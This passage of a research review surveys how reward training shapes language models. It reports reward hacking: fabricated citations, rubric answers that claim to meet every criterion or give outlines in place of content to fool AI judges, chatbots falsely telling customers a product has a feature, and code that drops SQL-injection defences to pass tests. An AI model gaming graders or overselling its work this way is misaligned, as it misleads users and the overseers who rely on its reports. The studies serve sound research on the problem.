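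Models trained by other developers also invent evidence. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models, some before and some after post-training, the stage that includes supervised and preference training. The fabrication rate was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the original ones. Asking for an equally long answer without citations had a smaller effect, so length alone does not explain the increase.

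Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the sources existed. It ranked the post-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, largely because those answers contained more citations. Naboulsi's answer to whether this is reward hacking is still "possibly, but not proven". Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but it did not, and the models may have just been following the instruction to cite something. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training and checking whether fabrication changed with it.

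### Training on the right answer

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues report one such experiment, in which they trained models with the true standard as the reward. They rewarded a reading model only for choosing the correct answer, and a programming model only for passing every test. Evaluators then judged outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions.

This time correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted increased much less than under the original rewards. A developer who compared the two training methods by human approval would therefore have chosen the one that barely improved correctness.

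In the reading task, the model's explanations seem to be the reason. The reward depended only on the chosen answer, so training did nothing to improve the explanation for it. Evaluators generally found the explanations unconvincing and chose "unsure", which the study counted as disapproval. This comes close to showing directly that better work can go uncredited when its explanation is weak.

In the programming task, by contrast, evaluators became more confident in their verdicts, and their confidence matched the truth better. They could run the code, so they could see when a program worked. Approval may have stayed low partly because evaluators were accepting fewer wrong programs, which would be a success.

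The missing stories could also have affected this experiment. If the reading model saw only the opening of each passage, it may have chosen answers using clues in the options and lacked the evidence to defend them. "Unsure" would then have been a sensible response to a correct answer with no good support. The appendix describes the results without exact figures in the text, and Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this part.

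In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner and Chen (2024) trained models at OpenAI on school maths problems. Rewarding only correct final answers could make the models more accurate but their written solutions harder to check. When the reward also depended on convincing a smaller model that was learning to detect errors, people working under time pressure became better at judging the solutions. Rewarding clear explanations may therefore be worthwhile, as long as the answer also has to be right.

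### Help that nobody counted

Correctness is the closest measure of invisible help in these experiments, because evaluators could not reliably judge it in the time they had. It hardly changed in the main experiments by Wen and colleagues, and it rose in the corrected reading task. Approval can evidently grow without a matching improvement in the work, but neither result shows that the work got worse because the model was learning to make its help more visible.

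Developers also already know how to measure correct answers. None of these studies counted unrequested repairs, silent checks or mistakes avoided. A more direct test would place a second fault, such as the fixed time-zone offset, beside the bug a model has to fix. Researchers could then train copies of the same model with graders that differ only in whether they can detect the second repair, and count how often each copy makes that repair.

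Such a test would need current models. Wen and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, and reruns by Chandna and colleagues suggest that a newer model given the same poor information may behave differently. A more capable model might find the time-zone fault more easily, which would reduce the trade-off between fixing it and writing four good paragraphs. But it might also be better at writing a reply that makes the fix seem unnecessary.

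## Training experiments with checklists

A rubric can list faults to avoid as well as content to include. Researchers who train a model on rubrics can therefore check whether it avoids more or fewer of those faults after training, which the experiments on length and approval did not measure. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026), technical reports suggest that the developers of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 use rubric-like criteria in training or in preparing data, although the reports often give few details.

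### From criteria to a reward

Each criterion $k$ in a rubric has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for something desirable and negative for something undesirable. An AI judge reads the answer and sets $g_k$ to 1 if the criterion holds and to 0 if it does not. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine these verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1:

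$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

An answer earns credit for each desirable property it has and each undesirable property it lacks.

A presence-based criterion is met when the answer contains something, such as at least three symptoms of a disease. An absence-based criterion discourages a fault, such as a false claim or unwanted content. The sign of a criterion's weight doesn't show which type it is, because an absence-based criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" can have a positive weight.

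Suppose a rubric for a question about a child's fever has ten equally weighted criteria, nine presence-based and one absence-based, which forbids false statements. A concise answer that meets five of the presence-based criteria and says nothing false scores $(5+1)/10 = 0.6$. A padded answer that meets eight but gives a wrong dose scores $(8+0)/10 = 0.8$, so training favours the padded answer. The concise answer would score higher only if the ban on false statements had more than three times the weight of each other criterion.

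### Weak and strong judges

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using rubrics from RubricHub, a collection generated automatically from reference answers. For each subject, one training run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs much more to run. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but took no part in training. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini's judgments matched the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B's matched on 92% in both subjects.

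Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Rejected credits, medicine | Rejected credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. By the end of the medical run, about two in three new credits were for things no panel member could find in the answer. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise of about 25 percentage points.

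The judges made three kinds of error, roughly equally often. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when they inferred a statement the answer never made, or when the answer said something related to the topic but missed the specific point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in almost the same proportions.

Training with the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, still improved the model's score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The score rose from 0.214 to 0.293, then slipped to 0.277. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

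Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became without the rubric. In all four runs, the amount by which this gap had shrunk closely tracked the panel's score. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking or began to widen midway through training, at about the time the panel's score peaked, while the training reward did not reveal the problem.

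### The same answers judged without a rubric

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer if the rubric leaves out something important. The panel of three models tested for this by comparing answers from before and after the medical run that used the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't.

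The panel members also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric.

| Quality | Untrained model | Change after training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | −1.02 |

When the panel judged without the rubric, it followed instructions that favoured the untrained model's style. It had to pay special attention to factual correctness and score an answer that listed many items with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate one. Someone who wanted thorough coverage might choose differently.

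A separate count of factual claims supports part of the panel's verdict. During training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and the number of incorrect claims rose. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims, but not a higher proportion of them. This suggests that the number of errors rose mainly because the answers made more claims.

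The economic model of a worker with two tasks does not determine whether visible and invisible help compete. Here they do, even if extra effort is no burden to the language model, because each added claim could be wrong.

### What the rubrics rewarded

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts by what the judge had to check. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified.

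| Criteria | Share of weight | Satisfied before training | Satisfied after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All presence-based | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Safety disclaimers only | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| All absence-based | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| Bans on false statements only | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Bans on unwanted content only | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

Safety disclaimers improved most, and a model can satisfy them by adding a stock sentence about seeing a doctor. Compliance with bans on unwanted content fell by about six points. This is some evidence for the fourth link, that training reduces invisible help, because one form of restraint declined while displayed content increased. However, the drop is modest and concerns only faults that somebody had thought to list. The evidence on correctness is also mixed, since compliance with the bans on false statements rose slightly but the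 panel rated factual correctness lower.

The researchers describe the link between presence-based criteria and the decline as correlational. They did not train a second model on rubrics with a different balance, so they cannot say that the balance caused the decline. They ran each configuration only once and used a panel of AI models to judge quality, although the panel's verdicts on individual criteria matched those of medical and science experts reasonably well.

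The paper repeats the analysis on HealthBench, where absence-based criteria hold 22.5% of the weight. The trained model again gained completeness (+0.84) and lost correctness (−0.42) and conciseness (−1.38), but its overall rating fell by only 0.24. The paper treats the smaller effects as consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, but those rubrics do not explain the smaller fall in ratings because they were not used to train the model or produce the ratings. A difference in the questions is a more likely reason.

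### Why faults are harder to list than contents

Mahmoud and colleagues argue that rubric writers can list the facts, warnings and formatting an answer should contain, but not all the ways it could be misleading, bloated, tangential, overconfident or subtly false. This is partly because they often start from a good answer, which shows them what to include but not which mistakes its author avoided. The faults that matter may also appear only during training, after the rubric is finished.

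Checking an answer for faults is also harder than checking that it includes something. A judge can confirm that an answer lists three symptoms by finding one sentence, but has to check every claim to confirm that none is false.

Instructions for writing rubrics can add to the imbalance. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses a prompt to have a language model write the criteria. The prompt classes critical facts and safety checks as essential, and treats a response that omits one as invalid. It allows an optional criterion about conciseness "if brevity is valued". Even its pitfall category covers common omissions as well as common mistakes.

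These habits mean that restraint earns little credit. A rubric for the date bug could easily include criteria for identifying the faulty line, explaining the ambiguous format and reporting the test results. To credit the assistant for leaving working code alone, the rubric's writer would need a criterion for each function it might have changed, or one general criterion against unnecessary changes. The general criterion is more practical, but it would be only one of many, and the judge would have to read the whole change to apply it.

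Giving absence-based criteria much more weight would reward empty answers, which satisfy all of them. In the fever example, an empty answer scores 0.1, but it would score 0.5 if the ban on false statements weighed as much as the nine content criteria combined. Rubric writers therefore have a good reason to reward content, and an even balance between the two kinds of criteria is not obviously the right goal.

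### Making up for a missed decision

Rubrics discourage omissions in general, but they may barely penalize the omission that matters most. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) attributes this to adding criteria together. In a sum, a reminder to drink water can earn as many points as a correct decision to send someone to hospital, and the reminder is much easier for a model to produce. An answer that misses the decision can make up the lost points with advice nobody asked for.

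Before training the model, the researchers edited its answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3. Paraphrasing an answer without changing its meaning changed the reward by 1.1 points, so the effects of the deletion and the needless test were too small to distinguish from noise.

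The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and scored it on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each question, the kind of measure that published work usually reports. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that the researchers kept out of training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text.

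To find the cause, the researchers changed one part of the training at a time.

| Training | Appropriateness |
|---|---|
| None | 54.1 |
| Standard sum of criteria | 26.0 |
| Sum, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 |
| Sum, with more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if a whole group holds | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score for the list | 36.7 |
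| Sum, with one added criterion about answering what the person asked | 34.2 |

Shortening the answers barely helped, so length was not the main cause. A KL penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop most of the learning.

The study concludes that summing is largely responsible, and it disputes Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that rubrics omit important faults. But the last row of the table, from the study's appendix, also supports their explanation. Adding one missing criterion to the ordinary sum recovered almost as much as grouping the existing ones. Some of that gain is unsurprising, since the added criterion measures nearly the same thing as the physician criteria. Each of these changes recovered less than half of the loss.

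An earlier result also suggests that partial credit is a problem. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. Rewarding the model only when it met every criterion produced a final score of 58.1, compared with 53.6 when the reward was proportional to the number met. But the final test also counted only complete success, which gave the all-or-nothing reward an advantage.

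The size of the fall in appropriateness depends heavily on the judge model. The 28-point figure comes from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose judgments agree with physicians' almost as well as physicians agree with one another. A judge from the same family as the training judge measured a fall of only 8 points. When two judges compared medical answers without a rubric, one chose the untrained model's answer in 66% of the pairs with a clear winner and the other in 94%.

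The effect of training on summed rubrics also varied by subject. Scores on a general set of appropriateness criteria fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. In science, one of the two judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained model in about 1% of decided pairs and the other in 90%, apparently because they disagreed about whether greater completeness was worth the extra length.

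### Answers that claim to be correct

Models can also earn credit by claiming to have met the criteria. Early in their experiments, He and colleagues found answers that included claims such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!", which misled the judge into giving high scores. They trained a more accurate judge and added criteria, including one against verbose self-evaluation. Without the added criteria, the model tended to write such claims or overlong answers. The paper gives examples but does not report how common the behaviour was.

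In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) also found that their model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria without improving. They studied answers with suspiciously high scores and wrote a further rubric to penalise the patterns they found. In their system, an answer that fails a check for reward hacking can lose the credit it earned on every other criterion. Recognised forms of reward hacking, according to Shan and Shao, include repeating a rubric's keywords, as in "I have ensured safety", and padding an answer to make it look complete.

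In *OPD Before RL* (October 2026), Wang, Shi and colleagues measured how far such claims can spread. A larger model was given the rubrics for a set of science questions and wrote answers meant to maximise the score. A smaller model was trained to imitate those answers, then trained by reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the judge. After 600 steps, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of the smaller model's answers for mentioning the rubric or describing their own correctness, structure or length.

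The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone and to quote supporting text. The average score across all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404. One question required a derivation in statistical physics. The model's answer described a derivation without providing it and included claims that it was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The judge gave this answer full marks, while another model's answer that supplied formulas scored 0.648.

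In a separate run where the larger model had no instruction to maximise the score, the smaller model developed a different habit of writing outlines instead of answers. It told the reader to "provide a quantitative example" without giving one. The judge gave one such outline 30 out of 30. A rule for spotting outlines flagged 42.6% of the answers, and regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

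These are the most extreme cases of visible help in the training experiments, because the answers show signs of a benefit without providing it. They resemble the "considered edge cases" item that the explaining assistant ticked, and an agent that reported on its work this way would be overselling it.

However, this behaviour was common only in Wang and colleagues' baseline method. In their own method, the smaller model wrote its own answers and learned from the larger model's word-by-word predictions before reinforcement learning began. The phrase search flagged only 1.7% of this model's answers, and regrading lowered its score only from 0.894 to 0.889. The researchers suggest that the baseline model learned to claim compliance by imitating complete answers, and that reinforcement learning then strengthened the habit because the judge rewarded it. Rubric rewards alone therefore did not always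 produce the behaviour, even with a judge that was easy to fool.

### When training on rubrics helps

Better judges reduce the harm but do not eliminate it. In the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the stronger judge more than halved the fall in overall quality in medicine and cut it from 1.65 points to 0.31 in science. The untrained model still won more often in science when judges did not see the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair the rubrics before training, while *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides some criteria at each step.

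Training on rubrics also produces real improvements. The model trained by He and colleagues met every criterion on 58.1% of prompts, up from 51.4%. Huang and colleagues used about 5,000 training examples to raise their model's average on seven open-ended benchmarks by 5.2 points. With a judge that gave no credit for unsupported claims, Wang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model still improved from 0.582 to 0.673 on HealthBench during reinforcement learning.

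Most of these gains were measured by AI judges applying further criteria, and these judges could share the training judge's blind spots. Results on tests with fixed answers are more mixed. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, ordinary rubric training on science questions raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 42.9 to 49.8. Training on medical rubrics left the same model's score on medical exam questions almost unchanged and lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's score by 2.6 points.

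Training with rubrics does not always make answers longer. *Autorubric* (2026) reports training a 4-billion-parameter model on expert-written criteria from the benchmark by He and colleagues. On 81 validation prompts, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while the average answer length fell 33%, from 1,097 to 733 tokens. The gain in score is small, and the researchers used the same prompts to choose which version of the model to report. Prompts in this benchmark often limit length or forbid certain content, so meeting the criteria often requires leaving things out.

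Rubrics can also reward restraint in style. Huang and colleagues trained a model with a rubric for short, plain sentences, understated emotion and no preaching, and its prose became plainer and less didactic. A judge can recognise plain prose by reading the answer, but it would also need to see the code to credit an assistant for leaving working code unchanged.

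## Comparisons of immediate ratings with later outcomes

Some benefits, like that of the time-zone repair, appear only after the grader has scored the work. Researchers have studied these delayed benefits in shopping advice, clarifying questions and code, usually by scoring the same work once at the normal time and again after a real or simulated consequence.

A gap between the immediate and later scores shows only that the immediate score misses something. To learn whether training on the immediate score makes the missed benefit rarer, researchers need to compare models trained on different rewards, which few studies have done.

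### Shopping advice

*RLHS* makes both comparisons. In its main setting, a chatbot advises a customer who is choosing between three products, such as televisions. The chatbot has a table of each product's price and eight features. The customer cannot see the features and has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution. Some entries in the table are "not specified", and the chatbot can guess at these. After the conversation, the customer buys one of the products or nothing.

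The study scores the customer's real benefit, or true utility, as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $1,860 for an 8K television when the cheapest one costs $1,438 therefore gets 0.77.

A large Llama model played the customers and supplied the feedback, choosing which of two shops had given better service. With immediate feedback, it chose on the basis of the conversation alone. With partial hindsight, it first learned whether the purchased product met the requirement. The researchers trained smaller Llama models on 10,000 such choices, using both PPO and direct preference optimisation (DPO). These are the results for Llama-2-7B:

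| Training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. True utility averaged −0.71, and a customer who left without buying anything would have scored 0, so the advice was worse than none. That average implies that at least 71% of customers bought something without the feature they needed. In one example, the chatbot said that all three televisions could play 3D films, although the table did not specify this for the cheapest one, which the customer bought. The same pattern appeared in advice about restaurants and online courses.

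This supports the fourth link, that training reduces invisible help. The model stopped honestly telling customers when a product lacked a feature, which would have saved them from a bad purchase. But the setting is unusually favourable to the effect, because every conversation depends on a fact the customer cannot check, and nothing else in the reward penalises a false answer.

The researchers also tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, each of whom used one version in one of ten shopping scenarios. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, rated the service again, and chose whether to keep or return the product.

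| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who had only the first row would see almost no difference between the two chatbots. The first rating correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but no correlation was detectable for the other. The purchases were imaginary and the chatbots' replies were written in advance, so the results are better evidence about these ten scenarios than about shopping in general.

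The simulated customers seem to have been reasonable substitutes for people. In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the Llama model's choice of shop every time, though ten matches out of ten is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 74%.

### What a simulated outcome changes

A rater who has not seen the outcome has to predict it, and the chatbot can influence the prediction. *RLHS* expresses this by comparing two values. Let $U(s)$ be the benefit the customer can expect if the world is in state $s$, for example if the chosen television really has 8K resolution. The value with foresight and the value with hindsight are

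$$V_{\text{fore}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}\,[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hind}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}\,[U(s)].$$

The first average uses the rater's beliefs $b$ after the conversation, and the second uses the predictions $P$ of a world model, a program that simulates what happens next. A false claim about 8K resolution raises the first average by changing $b$, but it doesn't change $P$ as long as the world model is never given the conversation. The claim can then affect the second average only through what the customer does, such as buying the wrong television, which lowers it.

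This removes only part of the incentive to look helpful. The rater still remembers the conversation and may reward a pleasant manner. The chatbot can also exploit whatever the simulation leaves out. In one example from the paper, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two of the three models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight said that only the $950 model did. The customer bought it and would learn that the racks adjusted, but not that an equally suitable model cost $180 less. Full information about all three products, which the study calls oracle hindsight, would have exposed the omission.

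The simulation also has to run for long enough. The paper proves that if it stops after $N$ steps, the estimated difference in benefit between two policies is wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before, and $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest possible rewards per step. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the limit is 9 when $N = 0$ and about 0.05 after 50 steps. It covers only the benefits lost by stopping early and assumes that the simulated steps are accurate. A simulation of the date bug that ended in February would give the quiet assistant no credit for the time-zone repair. Nor would one that ran until July but got the effect of a fixed offset wrong.

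In the shopping experiment, replacing the large Llama world model with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model reduced true utility after PPO only from 0.18 to 0.12. This result may not carry over to career advice, because predicting how a year of it will turn out is much harder than working out whether a television has a feature. *RLHS* argues that a chatbot has no incentive to distort an inaccurate world model, because its words cannot influence the simulated outcome. This addresses persuasion, but training could still favour whatever advice the world model consistently overrates.

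### Questions that delay the answer

The same problem arises on a smaller scale when a model asks a clarifying question. For example, a user who asks about "football" may mean either of two sports. A rater who compares a full answer with a clarifying question sees one finished reply and one that has not yet helped. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this leads raters to prefer complete answers that presume too much. Movva and colleagues found a preference for direct advice in HH-RLHF, which is consistent with that suspicion.

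An alternative is to let the conversation continue before labelling it. Several simulated users ask the same question with different answers in mind. Each replies to the model's clarifying question, and the model then answers. The clarifying question's score is the share of users who got the answer they wanted.

The researchers first used imitation to train models to ask clarifying questions. They then had each model write several questions for every query and ranked these in different ways for further training. One ranking came from a reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences, and another was based on the answers given after the simulated user replied. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which measure how well the final answers match those the users wanted.

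| How the questions were ranked | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Answers after the user's reply | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The single-turn reward model poorly predicted which questions would help, but training on its rankings did not make the questions much worse. This is good evidence that an immediate score can miss a delayed benefit, but it is not evidence that training on the score destroys that benefit. The comparison also cannot show whether single-turn training discourages models from asking questions at all, because all of these models always asked one.

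Some of the gain may come from the simulation, because the simulated users knew the answer they were looking for and their replies could contain hints. Real people usually do not know the answer. The researchers discarded replies that stated the answer outright, but with Llama 2, scores still rose from 31.0 to 38.3 on unambiguous queries, where there should be little to clarify.

Another model could either ask a question or answer directly. To discourage needless questions, the researchers counted a tie as a win for the direct answer. With Llama 2, this model asked a question 56% of the time and scored 24.3, compared with about 21 for models that always answered directly.

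*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to longer conversations. Its method scores a reply by simulating several ways the conversation with the user could continue and averaging their scores. Each continuation scores higher for completing the task and for engaging the user, and lower the more text the user has to read.

The choice of reward can reverse which of two replies scores higher. In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. The first reply supplies code that also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user did not want. The second asks about the user's requirements first. An AI judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the first reply because it looked more complete. Both replies scored zero on a test of the task, because the first was wrong and the second had no code yet. When the replies were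 rated on simulated continuations of the conversation, the second scored much higher, as its question led to code that passed every test.

In a document-editing task, Wu and colleagues trained some models on immediate rewards and others on simulated continuations. The models trained on continuations produced better documents with less text to read, even when the immediate reward included the same components. On a separate set of questions, the model trained on continuations asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16%, but it answered clear questions directly only 72% of the time, down from 90%.

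In a study of 201 participants who wrote a document with an AI assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. Ratings of the original model fell in the later turns while those of the trained model rose, so a rating after the first few turns would have understated the difference. No participant used a model trained on immediate rewards, however, so only the simulations compare the two kinds of training.

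Even a reward for the whole conversation does not show which turns deserve credit. *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a critic that uses extra information during training to score each turn separately. This raised success rates on collaborative programming and design tasks by six percentage points over other multi-turn training methods.

### Code that passes its tests

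Tests strictly check what they cover, but maintainers also care whether code is readable, fits the project and leaves other features working. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), Whitfill and colleagues asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches written by five AI models released between 2024 and 2025. All but 31 of the patches had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software issues. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

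Reviewers would have rejected roughly half of the models' patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for the reviewers' strictness. They accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had merged, and dividing each acceptance rate by 68% still left the models' scores about 24 percentage points lower under review than under the tests. Some rejected patches did not fix the reported problem, and some broke unrelated code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

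METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their patches after review. A maintainer's verdict is also an immediate rating, although a better-informed one. It is a proxy for how hard the code would be to maintain later, which nobody measured.

Security is easier to check, because researchers can attack the finished program. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) introduced SusVibes, a set of 186 programming tasks, and found exploitable vulnerabilities in over 70% of the agents' working solutions. The gap persists in newer models. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol passed the functional tests on 84.4% of the tasks but passed both the functional and the security tests on only 21.5%, which means about three-quarters of its working solutions failed on security.

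That rate should not be applied to ordinary programming, because SusVibes consists of feature requests that human programmers had themselves implemented insecurely. The security tests also misclassify some solutions. Wang and colleagues found that human-written tests rejected 12.8% of secure Python solutions, often because they required a detail of the original fix, and accepted 3.8% of vulnerable ones. If the same error rates held on SusVibes, about 26% of GPT-5.6 Sol's working solutions would be secure, compared with the measured 25%.

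*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports a smaller gap. Leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten SusVibes tasks. Across thirteen current models, the more capable ones also wrote more secure and more maintainable code. This counts against the simple view that each generation gives up hidden quality for better test results, although the models differ in far more than their rewards.

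A model can leave out a safeguard that it is able to write. In *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026), Kimi-2.6 wrote three programs that reassemble network data from fragments. All three passed the public tests, but 22 of 25 attacks on them succeeded. The programs never checked for overlapping fragments, although the model's instructions listed that rule. The tests never required a program to refuse bad data. In another condition, the same model included the check, and only 2 of 27 attacks succeeded. Other flaws are easy to miss in review. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes agents that wrote passwords and signing keys directly into login code that was often otherwise correct.

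### Training on tests alone

None of these measurements shows whether rewarding the models for passing tests made their code less secure. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) come closest to answering this in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. They trained copies of the same Qwen models with PPO on different rewards: only unit tests, only a program that detects faults, or the average of the two.

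One set of tasks involved database queries. If a program pastes a user's input straight into a query, an attacker can type in their own commands, which is called SQL injection. The usual defence is to pass the input separately from the query. The table shows how many of 85 new tasks the 7-billion-parameter model handled correctly.

| Reward | Passed tests | Passed security check | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
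| None (original model) | 55 | 75 | 50 |
| Tests only | 74 | 5 | 3 |
| Security check only | 54 | 85 | 54 |
| Both | 73 | 85 | 73 |

Training on tests produced 19 more working programs and almost eliminated the secure ones. The share of secure programs also fell in the two smaller models, from 46% to 8% and from 54% to 5%. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a visible reward can reduce a benefit it does not measure. The detector tends to flag too many programs, so some of the flagged ones may have been safe. But it had passed 75 of the original model's programs, so training clearly changed how the model wrote queries.

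The loss of security was also unnecessary. The model rewarded for both qualities passed the security check with every program and solved only one task fewer than the model rewarded for tests alone. Function and security therefore hardly conflicted, and the collapse in security looks more like an accident than a trade-off. Perhaps pasting the input into the query was an easier way to get a working program early in training, and the model rewarded for tests alone kept doing it. Yao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

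The effect was much weaker elsewhere. On tasks covering 17 kinds of security weakness, training the largest model on tests alone lowered its pass rate on the security check only from 39% to 35%. The share of programs that both worked and passed the check rose from 11% to 29%, because many more programs worked. Maintainability, which the researchers measured by checking for problems such as missing type annotations, stayed at about 15% for the largest model.

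The perfect security scores may overstate how secure the code was, because they came from the same detector that supplied the training reward. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained similar models using unit tests and this detector, then evaluated them with separate tests. The 7-billion-parameter model's code was both working and secure 57.1% of the time. The 3-billion-parameter model's rate eventually fell while its training reward kept rising.

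Le and colleagues got better results from a reward based on running attacks on each program and checking what happens, which raised the larger model's figure to 68.7%. Much like simulated purchases for shopping advice, the attacks replace a judgement about how the work looks with an observation of its consequences. They also have the same weakness, since the reward does not penalize a fault that no attack triggers.

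There is less evidence from current agents. Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on solutions that had passed both functional and security tests, and its rate of working, secure solutions on SusVibes rose from 2.1% to 5.9%. Most of that gain came from the model writing more working programs, since the secure share of working programs rose only from about 16% to 21%. They did not test whether training on working solutions chosen without regard to security would have lowered that share.

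## Observations of released models

Developers rarely publish the rewards they train on, so outsiders can study most released models only by observing their behavior. These observations can establish that agents overstate their work in real use, and roughly how often. They are weaker evidence of why, because outsiders cannot compare a released model with a copy trained on different rewards.

### Agents that oversell their work

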